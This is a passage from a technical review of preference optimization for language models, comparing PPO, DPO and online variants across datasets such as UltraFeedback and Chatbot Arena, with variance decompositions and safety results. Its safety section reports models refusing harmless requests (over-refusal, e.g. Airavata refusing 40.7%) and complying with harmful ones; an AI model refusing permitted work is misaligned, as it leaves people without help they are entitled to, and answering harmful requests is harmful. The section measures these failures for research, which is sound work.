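PPO has a higher overall score than DPO on all five datasets, by 0.7 points on average. Averaged over both algorithms, scores range from 55.3 for Chatbot Arena to 61.6 for UltraFeedback. This 6.3-point range is about nine times PPO's lead. The comparison slightly overstates the effect of the data because there are five datasets but only two algorithms, and the range of five random numbers is on average twice the gap between two. Even after halving, the range across datasets is more than four times PPO's lead.

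Ivison and colleagues report that PPO's lead is statistically significant (p below 0.05). The rounded overall scores give a p-value of about 0.04, which rises to about 0.11 without Chatbot Arena. This test treats the five datasets as the sample and does not measure how much a score would change if someone repeated the training. The paper gives only one score per combination. PPO on UltraFeedback, with the same setup, has an overall score of 62.2 in the main results and 61.7 in an appendix. The paper does not explain the half-point difference, which is nearly as large as PPO's average lead.

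The tuning was reasonable but not equal across datasets. In pilot runs on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, Ivison and colleagues tried three values of beta and three learning rates for DPO, and four values of beta and several batch sizes for PPO. They used the resulting settings on all five datasets. They trained DPO for three passes through the data and PPO for one.

They also repeated the UltraFeedback runs with Llama 3 8B, after SFT on the same instruction data. DPO scored 64.1 and PPO 64.9, although the paper's text describes DPO as better. Switching from Llama 2 13B to Llama 3 8B added about 3 points under either algorithm, which is more than the effect of the algorithm and about half the range between datasets.

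#### The figures of 8% and 2.5%

Later work often summarizes the study with two numbers. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites an 8% improvement from better data and 2.5% from using PPO instead of DPO. Both figures come from the study's abstract, but they measure different things. The 8 points are the best models' gain over the SFT checkpoint in instruction following and truthfulness, so they compare training on good preference data with no preference training. The 2.5 points are PPO's largest lead over DPO in mathematics.

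The table allows a fairer comparison within each category. In instruction following, the best and worst dataset averages differ by 6.8 points, while the two algorithms differ by 0.1. In truthfulness, the gap is 15.2 points between datasets and 2.5 between algorithms. In coding, the gaps are 4.5 and 2.9. The data have the larger effect in all three categories, but only narrowly in coding.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* also cites the study as evidence that DPO can match PPO when the preference data are good, but the results don't support this. On UltraFeedback, the best dataset, PPO led DPO by 1.2 points overall, as large a lead as on any other dataset.

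#### Reward models and prompts

PPO also depends on the reward model and on the prompts the model answers during training. Ivison and colleagues compared reward models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, trained either on UltraFeedback alone or on a mixture of about 260,000 pairs.

They first tested the reward models without further training. Tülu 2 generated 16 answers to each prompt, and each reward model picked one. This improved on the SFT checkpoint by 5.8 points with the smaller UltraFeedback reward model and by 10.3 with the larger one. When they used the same reward models in PPO, most of this difference disappeared, and the four resulting models scored between 61.6 and 62.8 overall. The larger UltraFeedback reward model did best, mainly because it raised GSM8K accuracy from 53% to 58%.

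Prompts helped when they closely matched the test. With prompts from GSM8K's training set and a 70B reward model, accuracy on GSM8K reached 62%, compared with 46% for the SFT checkpoint. But adding mathematics and coding prompts to UltraFeedback's general ones lowered the overall score by 0.3 to 0.7 points with all four reward models.

Ivison and colleagues conclude that data matter most, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts. This order, based on another model, does not fit their Llama 3 results, where the prompts made the largest difference. Using mixed prompts reduced the overall score from 65.8 to 58.9, below the SFT checkpoint's 61.3, and the reasoning score fell by 20 points. This may have been a single failed run.

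### Dividing up the variation

Unlike a range, which uses only the highest and lowest averages, a variance decomposition uses all ten scores in a category. It adds up the squared distances of the scores from the overall average and divides the total among the dataset, the algorithm and their interaction. *SafetyRepro* (2026) uses the same kind of calculation to estimate how much of the variation in alignment benchmark scores comes from the choice of model and how much from evaluation settings such as the prompt template.

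Write $y_{ij}$ for the score with dataset $i$ and algorithm $j$, $\bar y_{i\cdot}$ for a dataset's average, $\bar y_{\cdot j}$ for an algorithm's average and $\bar y$ for the average of all ten scores. The three sums of squares are

$$SS_{\text{data}}=2\sum_i(\bar y_{i\cdot}-\bar y)^2,\qquad SS_{\text{alg}}=5\sum_j(\bar y_{\cdot j}-\bar y)^2$$

$$SS_{\text{int}}=\sum_{i,j}(y_{ij}-\bar y_{i\cdot}-\bar y_{\cdot j}+\bar y)^2$$

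The factors are 2 and 5 because each dataset average covers two scores and each algorithm average covers five. The overall average for safety is 88.71.

| | DPO | PPO | Dataset average | Distance from 88.71 | Distance squared | Interaction (PPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 92.0 | 92.6 | 92.30 | +3.59 | 12.9 | −0.83 |
| Chatbot Arena | 67.3 | 79.4 | 73.35 | −15.36 | 235.9 | +4.92 |
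| HH-RLHF | 93.4 | 92.8 | 93.10 | +4.39 | 19.3 | −1.43 |
| Nectar | 93.3 | 92.6 | 92.95 | +4.24 | 18.0 | −1.48 |
| UltraFeedback | 91.9 | 91.8 | 91.85 | +3.14 | 9.9 | −1.18 |
| Average or sum | 87.58 | 89.84 | 88.71 | | 295.9 | |

The squared distances add up to 295.9, and doubling this gives a sum of squares of 591.9 for the dataset. The algorithm averages are each 1.13 points from the overall average, so the sum of squares for the algorithm is $5\times(1.13^2+1.13^2)$, or 12.8.

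The last column shows how far each PPO score is from what the two main effects predict. On Chatbot Arena, they predict 73.35 + 1.13, or 74.48, and the actual score is 4.92 higher. The DPO scores differ from their predicted values by the same amounts in the opposite direction. Squaring all ten differences and adding them gives an interaction sum of squares of 61.0.

The three sums add up to 665.7. The dataset therefore accounts for 88.9% of the variation in safety, the algorithm for 1.9% and the interaction for 9.2%. The next table gives the same calculation for every category.

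| | Total sum of squares | Dataset | Algorithm | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 665.7 | 89% | 2% | 9% |
| Truthfulness | 342.6 | 88% | 5% | 8% |
| Instruction following | 67.7 | 96% | under 0.1% | 4% |
| Coding | 57.4 | 43% | 37% | 20% |
| Reasoning | 34.0 | 52% | 12% | 35% |
| Factuality | 0.8 | 50% | 2% | 48% |
| Overall score | 44.8 | 96% | 3% | 1% |

These shares need a baseline, because a factor with more levels picks up more of the variation by chance. If the scores were pure noise, the dataset would account for 44% of the variation on average, the algorithm for 11% and the interaction for 44%. The shares for factuality look much like these. All ten factuality scores lie between 54.9 and 56.0, so there is little variation to explain.

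Coding is the main exception to the finding that data matters more than the algorithm. The algorithm explains 37% of the variation in coding scores, more than three times the share expected from noise, while the dataset's 43% is about the share expected from noise. *SafetyRepro* also uses a corrected share, Hays' omega squared, which subtracts the variation a factor would explain by chance. With the interaction as the estimate of chance variation, the algorithm explains about 31% and the dataset about 21%. Most of this variation comes from two datasets, StackExchange and Nectar, on which DPO fell well below the SFT checkpoint's coding score of 45.1. PPO stayed above that score on all five datasets.

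Even where the algorithm's share is small, PPO and DPO can also differ on individual benchmarks within a category. They are almost equal in instruction following, but Ivison and colleagues report that PPO led by an average of 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2. PPO probably trailed DPO on IFEval, the category's test of exact instructions such as a minimum word count.

### Removing Chatbot Arena

Nearly all the variation in safety comes from Chatbot Arena. Training on it reduced the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. The other eight scores lie between 91.8 and 93.4.

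| Safety | All five datasets | Without Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Range of dataset averages | 19.8 | 1.3 |
| PPO's average lead over DPO | +2.3 | −0.2 |
| Total sum of squares | 665.7 | 2.6 |
| Dataset share | 89% | 77% |
| Algorithm share | 2% | 3% |
| Interaction share | 9% | 20% |

Removing this one dataset, whose preferences made the model less safe, eliminates more than 99% of the variation. Without it, the large effect of data on safety and PPO's advantage both disappear.

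The remaining dataset share of 77% is a share of a total close to zero. A share measures a factor's effect relative to the others in the same experiment, not whether that effect is large enough to matter. It also depends on the levels the experimenter chose. Data will look unimportant if all four datasets are acceptable for safety, but one harmful dataset is enough to make it dominate. Similarly, DPO and PPO both work, and replacing one of them with a method that fails in training, as CISPO did in Li's runs, would have increased the algorithm's share.

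Chatbot Arena's low safety scores are unlikely to be due to a single bad run, so an analyst should not simply drop the dataset. A later collection from the same platform, with 34,269 pairs, scored even lower under DPO, at 58.1. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the platform's volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers. Another possibility is that the volunteers dislike refusals, which would lower the XSTest score. The published safety score combines XSTest with ToxiGen, so readers can't use it to separate the two explanations.

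The choice of dataset is likely to matter greatly for safety if a developer might use any public dataset, but it hardly matters among the other four. The same pattern is weaker in the overall score. Under DPO, the 14 datasets range from 51.5 to 61.0, and the lowest score is 56.2 without the two Chatbot Arena collections.

The algorithms differ most where the data are harmful. DPO lost 24.5 points of safety when trained on Chatbot Arena, and PPO lost 12.4. This 12.1-point gap makes up more than half of PPO's overall lead across the five datasets. PPO may have lost less because it trains on the model's own answers, but the gap may also reflect DPO's three passes through its data. In the other five categories combined, PPO scored lower than DPO on Chatbot Arena.

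### Large differences that cancel out

On Nectar, the overall scores of DPO and PPO differ by only 0.3 points, but they differ more in individual categories. DPO scored 68.1 on truthfulness and PPO scored 60.1, a gap larger than the range of overall scores across all five datasets. PPO led by 6.6 points in coding and 5.4 in reasoning. These leads slightly outweigh its deficits in truthfulness and in the other three categories, which are a point or less each.

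On this dataset, DPO raised truthfulness by 11.5 points over the SFT checkpoint and lowered coding by 6.1, while PPO raised truthfulness by 3.5 and left coding about the same. On UltraFeedback, however, PPO scored 2.2 points higher than DPO on truthfulness, so DPO is not generally better at producing truthful answers.

An average over many benchmarks can therefore make two algorithms look interchangeable even when they produce models with different strengths. For truthfulness, the algorithm accounts for 5% of the variation and the interaction accounts for 8%. The choice between DPO and PPO still matters a great deal to someone who has only Nectar to train on.

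### The larger step from base model to SFT

SFT produced the biggest change in safety, raising the score from 32.7 to 91.8 before any of these runs. Preference optimization then changed the score by no more than 1.6 points with either algorithm, except in the Chatbot Arena runs. The variance decomposition does not include the effect of SFT, because all ten models started from the same SFT checkpoint.

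*Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the original Tülu 2 paper, reports that the share of toxic completions on ToxiGen fell from 85.7% for the base model to 1.7% after SFT. If the safety score averages ToxiGen (with the scale reversed) and XSTest, the base model's XSTest score was about 51, compared with 85.3 after SFT, and most of the increase in the safety score comes from ToxiGen.

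The 84-point drop in toxicity on ToxiGen reflects both a change in the model and a change in how the evaluators prompted it. The evaluation gives a base model the beginning of a hateful text and records the continuation, which is usually in the same style. It gives a fine-tuned model the same text in a chat format and asks for a completion, so the model has an opportunity to refuse.

#### Where the SFT answers came from

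Much of the SFT data came from models that already had their own alignment training. The 2023 paper lists 330,490 examples before a final filtering step. The following sets consist mainly of text from OpenAI's models:

| Dataset | Examples |
|---|---|
| ShareGPT (conversations with ChatGPT) | 114,046 |
| WizardLM | 30,000 |
| Open-Orca | 30,000 |
| Code-Alpaca | 20,022 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 20,000 |
| Total | 214,068 |

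These make up about 65% of the mixture, so some of the safety Tülu 2 gained during SFT may have come from copying assistants that OpenAI had already trained with preference optimization. Many of these examples are ordinary questions or programming tasks and do not concern safety.

The choice of SFT data can also greatly affect toxicity. Ivison and colleagues found that 77.3% of completions from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 were toxic before fine-tuning. After SFT, the figure was 39.9% with an older mixture of human and model-written data, 12.6% with ShareGPT alone and 7.0% with the newer mixture. At 70 billion parameters, however, both mixtures reduced toxic completions to 0.5% or less.

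The 2024 study also scored two assistants that other developers had built on Llama 2 13B. Vicuna 1.5, from a line of models trained on ShareGPT conversations, scored 92.4 on safety. Nous Hermes scored only 43.9, so fine-tuning a model to follow instructions does not by itself make it safe. By contrast, replacing Llama 2 13B with Llama 3 8B while keeping Tülu 2's SFT data raised the safety score by only 1 point, from 91.8 to 92.8.

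### Later studies of preference data

The studies from 2025 and 2026 agree that preference data matter, but they are weak tests of whether data matter more than the algorithm. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) comes closest to testing this, because it uses one carefully selected pool of data with KTO, DPO, ORPO and SimPO. KTO trained on all 1,871 labelled answers. The other three need a good and a bad answer to the same prompt, which left them with 742 pairs from 614 prompts. The experiment tests whether the selected data are useful with more than one algorithm. As the paper points out, it doesn't compare the algorithms at equal sample sizes.

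The same study also shows that some changes in data have little effect. Selecting the data with a different judge or scoring guide replaced between 15% and 29% of the examples, but scores stayed between 7.45 and 7.48 on MT-Bench and between 56.6 and 57.0 on IFEval.

#### Five datasets on eight models

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, trained eight SFT models on each of five preference datasets, using only DPO. Their 14 benchmarks cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and instruction following, but not safety. TuluDPO, the largest dataset at about 270,000 pairs, gave every model its best average score. Dataset scores averaged over the eight models range from 44.7 to 47.4. Model scores averaged over the five datasets range from 34.2 to 58.3.

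Most of the differences between the models existed before DPO, which makes the models seem far more important than the data. Subtracting each SFT checkpoint's score leaves only what DPO added, and decomposing these gains gives a very different estimate of how much the models and the data matter.

| | Model | Dataset | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final scores | 97.5% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Gains over the SFT checkpoint | 28% | 53% | 18% |

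Both rows describe the same 40 training runs. The first row shows that getting the highest score depends on starting with a strong model. The second shows that the choice of preference data explains more of the gain from DPO than the choice of model does. The interaction comes largely from SmolLM3 3B, which gained 4.3 points with TuluDPO and lost 0.9 with the ORPO dataset (a set of pairs with the same name as the algorithm).

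The best dataset also depends on the task. With Llama 3.1 8B, a dataset containing only programming problems gave the highest coding scores but reduced IFEval accuracy from 72.5% to 69.9%, while TuluDPO raised it to 80.4%.

Djuhera and colleagues then built their own mixture, UltraMix, from the best pairs of all five datasets. It is 30% smaller than TuluDPO and scored 1.6 points higher on average across the eight models. They improved the mixture in stages after seeing where earlier versions did badly on the same benchmarks, so the gain might be smaller on other tests.

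#### What makes a preference pair useful

A preference dataset can be good because its chosen answers are good, its rejected answers are bad in ways that are useful for training, or its labels are accurate. The evidence for these explanations is mixed.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes that the quality of the chosen answers matters most and the quality of the rejected answers matters much less. A wider quality gap within a pair helps mainly because it usually comes with a better chosen answer.

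*Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) focuses more on the rejected answer. It sorts a model's answers to each prompt into seven reward levels and combines them into 21 preference datasets. DPO worked best when the rejected answer scored about two standard deviations below the average for its prompt. If the rewards follow a normal distribution, only about 2% of answers are worse, so the rejected answers that worked best were poor but usually not the worst available.

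These findings conflict less than they seem to. Chosen answers can explain most of the difference between good and bad datasets, and rejected answers can still matter once the chosen ones are good. Both studies focus mainly on DPO, so neither shows whether this also holds for PPO.

Ivison and colleagues found that the strength of the models that wrote the answers had little effect. They used DPO to train on three sets of 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs, with answers from strong, middling and weak models. The overall scores were 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5. They concluded that GPT-4's judgments of which answer was better mattered more than the quality of the answers. This is hard to reconcile with *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, although the three sets may have differed too little in quality to show an effect.

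Label accuracy is a plausible reason for differences between datasets. Djuhera and colleagues scored the pairs with an independent reward model, which gave the rejected answer the higher score in 20% to 30% of cases in four of their five datasets. Some of these disagreements are probably reward-model errors, and others involve answers of nearly equal quality. Filtering by reward alone also did not produce the best mixture.

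The best source of labels depends on the goal. In the 2024 experiments, synthetic datasets generally beat human ones, especially on truthfulness. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) tests how accurately models simulate the values of people in different countries. In its experiments, models trained on human preference labels kept their accuracy more consistently than models trained on GPT's labels. Neither source reliably made the simulations more accurate than they were before preference training, or more equal across countries.

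## Fixed answers compared with the model's own answers

PPO scored slightly higher than DPO in 2024 experiments by Ivison and colleagues. The two algorithms have different loss functions, and only PPO learns from answers that the model writes during training, so the comparison can't show how much each difference contributed. Separating the two effects requires experiments that change only the loss function or only the source of the answers.

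### Changing one thing at a time

An answer is on-policy if the current version of the model being trained wrote it, and off-policy if it came from a person, another model or a much earlier version of the same model. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) classifies methods by whether they train on on-policy answers and whether they lower the probability of bad answers as well as raise the probability of good ones.

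| | Fixed answers | On-policy answers |
|---|---|---|
| Only raises good answers | SFT on the chosen answers | SFT on the best of several new answers |
| Also lowers bad answers | DPO, IPO | PPO, online DPO |

Online DPO uses the same loss as DPO but trains the model on answers it writes during training. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a reward model ranks them, and the training program applies the DPO loss to a higher-ranked and a lower-ranked answer. The updated model then writes the next answers. Iterative DPO is a semi-online version in which the model trains on a large batch of its own answers before it writes more. Both versions normally need a reward model, so comparing them with ordinary DPO changes slightly more than the source of the answers.

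The opposite experiment, PPO on fixed answers, is harder to set up. If the answers were never replaced, clipping would soon stop PPO from making good tokens any more likely. Tajwar and colleagues instead varied how out of date PPO's answers were. The model generated between 64 and 256 answers at a time but always trained on 64 per update, so with larger batches the later updates used answers from an older version of the model. They ran similar tests with REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method without clipping.

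### One loss with two sources of answers

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) ran the most direct test of how the source of answers affects training. They used the IPO loss on both fixed and fresh answers. They first trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model on existing comparisons, then used it in place of human judges to relabel the data. In the offline version, they trained a 770-million-parameter model on the relabelled pairs. In the online version, the model wrote new pairs, and a smaller preference model trained on the same relabelled pairs picked the winners. The online version therefore received no extra judgements from the larger preference model.

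At the same KL divergence from the starting checkpoint, the online version generally won more of the comparisons scored by the stand-in judge. Its best score was also higher on all four tasks, by a clear margin on summarization and helpfulness and by less on harmlessness and Chatbot Arena. Tuning does not explain the online version's advantage, because Tang and colleagues tried several learning rates, values of beta and training lengths for the offline version and only one configuration for the online one.

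They then saved every pair from the online run. Training on these pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, apart from small numerical differences. When they shuffled the pairs and trained the starting checkpoint on them, most of the online run's advantage disappeared, although the loss, prompts, answers and labels were the same. The benefit evidently depended on the model seeing each answer at about the time it would have written it. Light shuffling did no harm, so the timing need not be exact. On Chatbot Arena, however, the shuffled pairs worked almost as well as the online run.

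Better answers did not close the gap either. Tang and colleagues had the finished online models write new pairs, which the stand-in judge labelled. A model trained offline on these pairs improved only slightly on the starting checkpoint, even though the answers were much better than its own. This seems to conflict with the later finding in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the quality of the chosen answers matters most. One possible reason is that the two answers in each pair differed too little to learn much from, since the same strong model wrote both. The fixed data that worked best for Tang and colleagues came from models close to the starting checkpoint, which resembles the first stage of online training.

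The offline models learned to rank answers, ordering 60% to 70% of the original pairs correctly. The online models stayed at around 50% or below but still wrote better answers. Tang and colleagues also report that the gap persisted with larger models and with a loss that does not contrast two answers. However, the models were still small by 2024 standards, and the evaluation used prompts from the training set.

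### When fresh answers matter

Tajwar and colleagues found that training on the model's latest answers helps more when the desired answers are far from what the model already writes. They tested this with artificial rewards for length. When the reward favoured the shortest possible answers, which the starting checkpoint rarely produced, PPO learned faster and better from up-to-date answers. The age of the answers made almost no difference when the reward favoured answers of about the average length in the data, which the model already wrote often.

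A third task used preference data in which 95% of the answers had been made artificially short, so the data no longer resembled the model's own output. Up-to-date answers helped here too, and the gaps in reward were larger. Outside the length tasks, REINFORCE with a 1.4-billion-parameter model and a reward model of human preferences also earned less reward as its answers became more out of date.

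Some reuse of old answers is harmless. PPO performed about as well with eight updates per answer as with one, probably because clipping excludes answers that have become too unlike the current model's. This agrees with the result for light shuffling. It also makes semi-online training more attractive, since generating answers takes much of the compute in online training.

The choice of loss also mattered. On fixed answers from UltraFeedback, DPO improved a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model much more than SFT on the chosen answers did. On fresh answers, online DPO did better than PPO on both tasks that required unusually short answers. The largest difference in these experiments was therefore between losses that make bad answers less likely and those that don't. But Tajwar and colleagues tested online DPO only on toy problems and the length tasks, so its advantage over PPO may not hold in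 real conversations.

### PPO and DPO when both use fresh answers

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) compared PPO with both ordinary and iterative DPO. Their dialogue experiments used Llama 2 7B and two datasets: HH-RLHF, and SafeRLHF, which has separate labels for helpfulness and safety. Their programming experiments used Code Llama and two collections of competition problems, APPS and CodeContest.

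| | HH-RLHF, reward | SafeRLHF, safe answers | SafeRLHF, helpfulness | APPS, easiest problems | CodeContest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | 52.1% | −2.1 | 38.6% | 15.2% |
| DPO | 0.611 | 95.8% | −2.9 | – | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 99.9% | −3.0 | 34.2% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 0.718 | 99.5% | +1.7 | 44.4% | 22.4% |

The dialogue scores come from reward models not used in training, and helpfulness is measured relative to Beaver, an existing model. The programming scores are the share of problems the 34-billion-parameter model solved in 5 attempts (APPS) or with 10 submissions picked from 1,000 attempts (CodeContest).

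On HH-RLHF, giving DPO the model's own answers closed 63% of the gap in reward between DPO and PPO. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers to ordinary DPO's by 42% to 30%, with the rest tied. It preferred PPO's answers to iterative DPO's by 36% to 28%. On SafeRLHF, iterative DPO matched PPO on safety but was still much less helpful.

The SafeRLHF result for ordinary DPO depended heavily on its data. When DPO started from the original SFT checkpoint and trained on all the pairs, it gave safe answers only 55.4% of the time. An extra round of SFT on safe answers raised this to 71.8%. Removing pairs in which both answers were unsafe raised it to 80.8%, and also removing those in which both were safe raised it to 95.8%. The last step lowered helpfulness from +2.5 to −2.9. PPO reached 99.5% without any of these changes. With the extra round of SFT, PPO's helpfulness rose to +4.5, so its lead over DPO from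 the same checkpoint is larger than the table shows.

DPO did poorly on programming problems even when it trained on the model's own answers. Iterative DPO scored below the SFT checkpoint on both APPS and CodeContest, and ordinary DPO produced no working solutions to the CodeContest problems. A program tested the code, so a faulty reward model can't be the cause. But on APPS, iterative DPO trained only partly on the model's own answers. The model wrote five solutions to each problem, and if all five failed, Xu and colleagues used a correct solution from the dataset as the chosen answer. This happened for many of the problems, probably the hardest ones.

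#### The opposite ranking

Spangher and colleagues also compared PPO with a version of DPO that collects new preferences during training, and found that DPO did better. They ran more than 3,500 training runs with 2-billion-parameter Gemma models on two tasks, Reddit summaries and HH-RLHF. For summaries, they tried a learned reward model and a rule that combines word overlap with a length penalty. They tested each algorithm with three values for each of three settings, or 27 combinations. A 7-billion-parameter judge then compared the best version of each algorithm with the SFT model on 200 prompts.

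| Win rate against the SFT model | Summaries | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69% | 69% |
| Online DPO | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| SFT on the best of several new answers | 68% | 58% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| KTO | 57% | 59% |
| DQN | 35% | 42% |

REINFORCE with a baseline subtracts the expected reward from the reward received. DQN is an older method best known for playing video games. With 200 prompts, the gap between two win rates has a standard error of nearly 5 points, so GRPO's 6-point lead over DPO on summaries could easily be due to chance. DPO's leads over PPO, 11 and 10 points, are each a little over two standard errors, and chance is a less likely explanation because DPO leads by a similar amount on both tasks.

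Spangher and colleagues put the judge's accuracy at 70%, which makes the win rates hard to interpret. If the judge erred at random in 30% of comparisons, even a model that always wrote the better answer would score only about 70%. GRPO scored 75%, so the errors are probably not random, and they may help some algorithms more than others. The ranking also depends on the task. IPO ties for second on summaries but barely beats the SFT model on HH-RLHF.

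#### Differences due to tuning

Xu and colleagues measured how much PPO depends on its settings. Their baseline PPO used batches of 64 answers and solved 18.0% of the easiest APPS problems, compared with 38.6% for the SFT checkpoint. Rescaling the advantages within each batch raised PPO's score to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and slowly updating the reference policy instead of keeping it frozen raised it to 44.4%. With the baseline settings, PPO would have finished 16 points behind iterative DPO instead of 10 points ahead.

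On HH-RLHF, the same three changes added 0.012 to PPO's reward, about a ninth of its lead over DPO. Tuning therefore determines the ranking on code but not in this dialogue experiment.

Spangher and colleagues tuned PPO's learning rate, KL penalty weight and sampling temperature, but didn't try any of these three changes. Leaving them out may have held PPO back, although the small effect on HH-RLHF suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. Their paper lists the best settings for each algorithm but not the scores of the other settings, so readers can't tell whether scores differ more between algorithms than between settings. On summaries with the learned reward model, most algorithms did best at the lowest learning rate tested, and some might have improved further at a lower one.

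### Performance outside the training data

All these comparisons test models on the kind of prompt they trained on. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, January 2026) also tests models on a different kind. In its largest shift, models trained to summarize informal Reddit posts had to summarize news articles. GPT-5-nano compared each summary with one written by a human. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B when both SFT and preference optimization used Reddit data.

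| Win rate against human summaries | Reddit | News | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 |
| DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 |
| KTO | 81.1% | 51.1% | 30.0 |
| ORPO | 61.0% | 35.3% | 25.7 |
| GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 |
| PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | −15.4 |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that offline methods specialize too much in their training domain and that online training prevents this. The differences in the last column fit this, but the news scores do not show an online advantage over DPO, since DPO, GRPO and PPO are within 2 points of one another. The online methods have smaller gaps because they did much worse on Reddit, the training domain, where PPO fell below the SFT checkpoint, so their smaller gaps are of little use. With another model, OLMo 3 7B, and SFT on both kinds of text, DPO won 66.9% of the news comparisons and GRPO won 55.9%.

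The settings may also have contributed. Each method had only one configuration, and DPO's learning rate was ten times that of PPO and GRPO, so the online methods may have changed the model less.

The preference data had a much larger effect on the news summaries. Karouzos and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B summarize news articles, then used its summaries as the chosen answers and the original human summaries as the rejected ones. Training on this data in both stages raised DPO's win rate on news from 58.1% to 78.5%. Similar synthetic data about Reddit posts raised it only to 62.9%, so most of the gain came from training on news text rather than from the stronger model's writing.

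#### Diversity of answers

An average win rate doesn't show whether a model gives nearly the same answer every time. To measure this, Karouzos and colleagues had the Llama model write 16 summaries for each of 500 prompts and calculated how much the summaries differed in meaning. The score is one minus the average similarity between pairs of summaries, so 0 means all the summaries have the same meaning.

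After SFT on Reddit data, the diversity score was 0.46. DPO reduced it to 0.24 and ORPO to 0.32. With the synthetic news data, the offline methods scored only 0.07–0.08, while PPO scored 0.22 and GRPO 0.25. Diversity was therefore about three times as high when models trained on their own answers, although DPO and GRPO had similar win rates on news with this data (78.5% and 80.2%). Karouzos and colleagues suggest that training a model on its own varied answers, with a KL penalty, keeps it from copying the larger model's habits too closely.

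About 10% of the summaries from models trained on synthetic data followed one template, which opened by stating what "the article discusses". The larger model used it about as often, but only 0.2% of the human summaries did. The judge saw one summary at a time, so it could not penalize the repetition. Low diversity may do little harm in factual summaries, but it matters more in creative writing or on questions where people reasonably disagree. The experiment covers only summaries by one model, so it does not show how much variety online training would preserve on such questions.

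### Algorithm or data

In dialogue and summarization, the source of the answers seems to matter more than the choice among losses that push bad answers down. On HH-RLHF, moving from ordinary to iterative DPO added 0.067 to the reward, and moving from iterative DPO to PPO added 0.040. The shuffling experiment is stronger evidence because it held the loss fixed. In programming, however, the difference between iterative DPO and PPO was larger than any gain from fresh answers. Spangher and colleagues also found a gap of about 10 points between PPO and DPO when both learned from new answers, so using new answers doesn't remove the need for a good algorithm.

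Whether sampling answers from the model counts as part of the algorithm or as data depends on when the model writes them. If the starting checkpoint writes them all before training, as in the Instruct experiments of Meng and colleagues, they are data, because a developer can save them and use them with any loss. In online training, each answer depends on all the updates before it, so only the training procedure can produce the right answers at each step. Tang and colleagues lost most of the benefit of online training when they kept the same pairs and changed only their order. Online sampling should therefore count as part of the algorithm. Iterative DPO falls in between, since each round uses a fixed dataset that depends on the previous round.

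This classification makes the algorithm's possible effect larger. But it doesn't overturn Ivison and colleagues' finding that the dataset mattered more than the choice between PPO and DPO, because their comparison already changed both the loss and the source of the answers.

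## Safety outcomes under different algorithms

Most of the comparisons so far measured helpfulness or mathematical ability, where models trained with well-tuned losses of the same type usually scored within a few points of one another. Safety is harder to compare because a model can fail in two opposite ways, by answering a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one, so two algorithms can produce models that have the same combined safety score but behave very differently.

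### Harmful answers and needless refusals

The harmful-answer rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers unsafely. Papers often call it the attack success rate. The needless-refusal rate, or over-refusal rate, is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. XSTest's F1 score combines both kinds of error, so it can hide the difference between two models, as in this invented example:

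| | Unsafe requests answered | Safe requests refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 of 200 | 0 of 250 | 88.9 |
| Model B | 0 of 200 | 50 of 250 | 88.9 |

Model A helps with a fifth of the unsafe requests, and model B refuses a fifth of the safe ones. F1 is twice the number of correct refusals, divided by the sum of that doubled number and the number of errors. Both models have an F1 of 8/9 (320/360 for model A and 400/450 for model B).

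*Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that adding DPO after SFT raised the share of safe responses on WildChat prompts from 86.0% to 94.2%, but lowered the share of XSTest's safe requests that the model accepted from 91.8% to 80.7%. The average of the two rates fell by only 1.5 points. The choice of preference pairs also strongly affected this tradeoff. With more conventional ways of selecting pairs, DPO could reach 100% safety, but acceptance of safe requests fell as low as 51.8%.

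A harmful-answer rate on its own has the same weakness as ToxiGen, since a model can lower it by refusing more of everything, as *DOG-DPO* (2026) points out. But a model that refuses more harmless requests does not necessarily answer fewer harmful ones. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation between the two rates across 21 models (r = −0.03). One of them, Airavata, refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.46 to +0.41, so a moderate correlation in either direction remains possible.

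Comparing published assistants can't show which algorithm caused a difference in safety. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 complied with about 70% of the harmful requests in a benchmark, but could not identify the cause because the model's alignment data and training procedure are not public.

### An early comparison of SFT, PPO and DPO

*More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) measured four models before and after each stage of training. The models were Llama 7B and the 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameter versions of Pythia, an older family of pretrained base models. SFT used the chosen answers from about 100,000 HH-RLHF comparisons, and PPO and DPO each started from the SFT checkpoint.

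The table gives the change from the pretrained base model to the end of training. The percentages are relative changes, averaged over the four models and both algorithms.

| | What the test measures | Change | Stage with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Most toxic of five continuations | Negligible | None |
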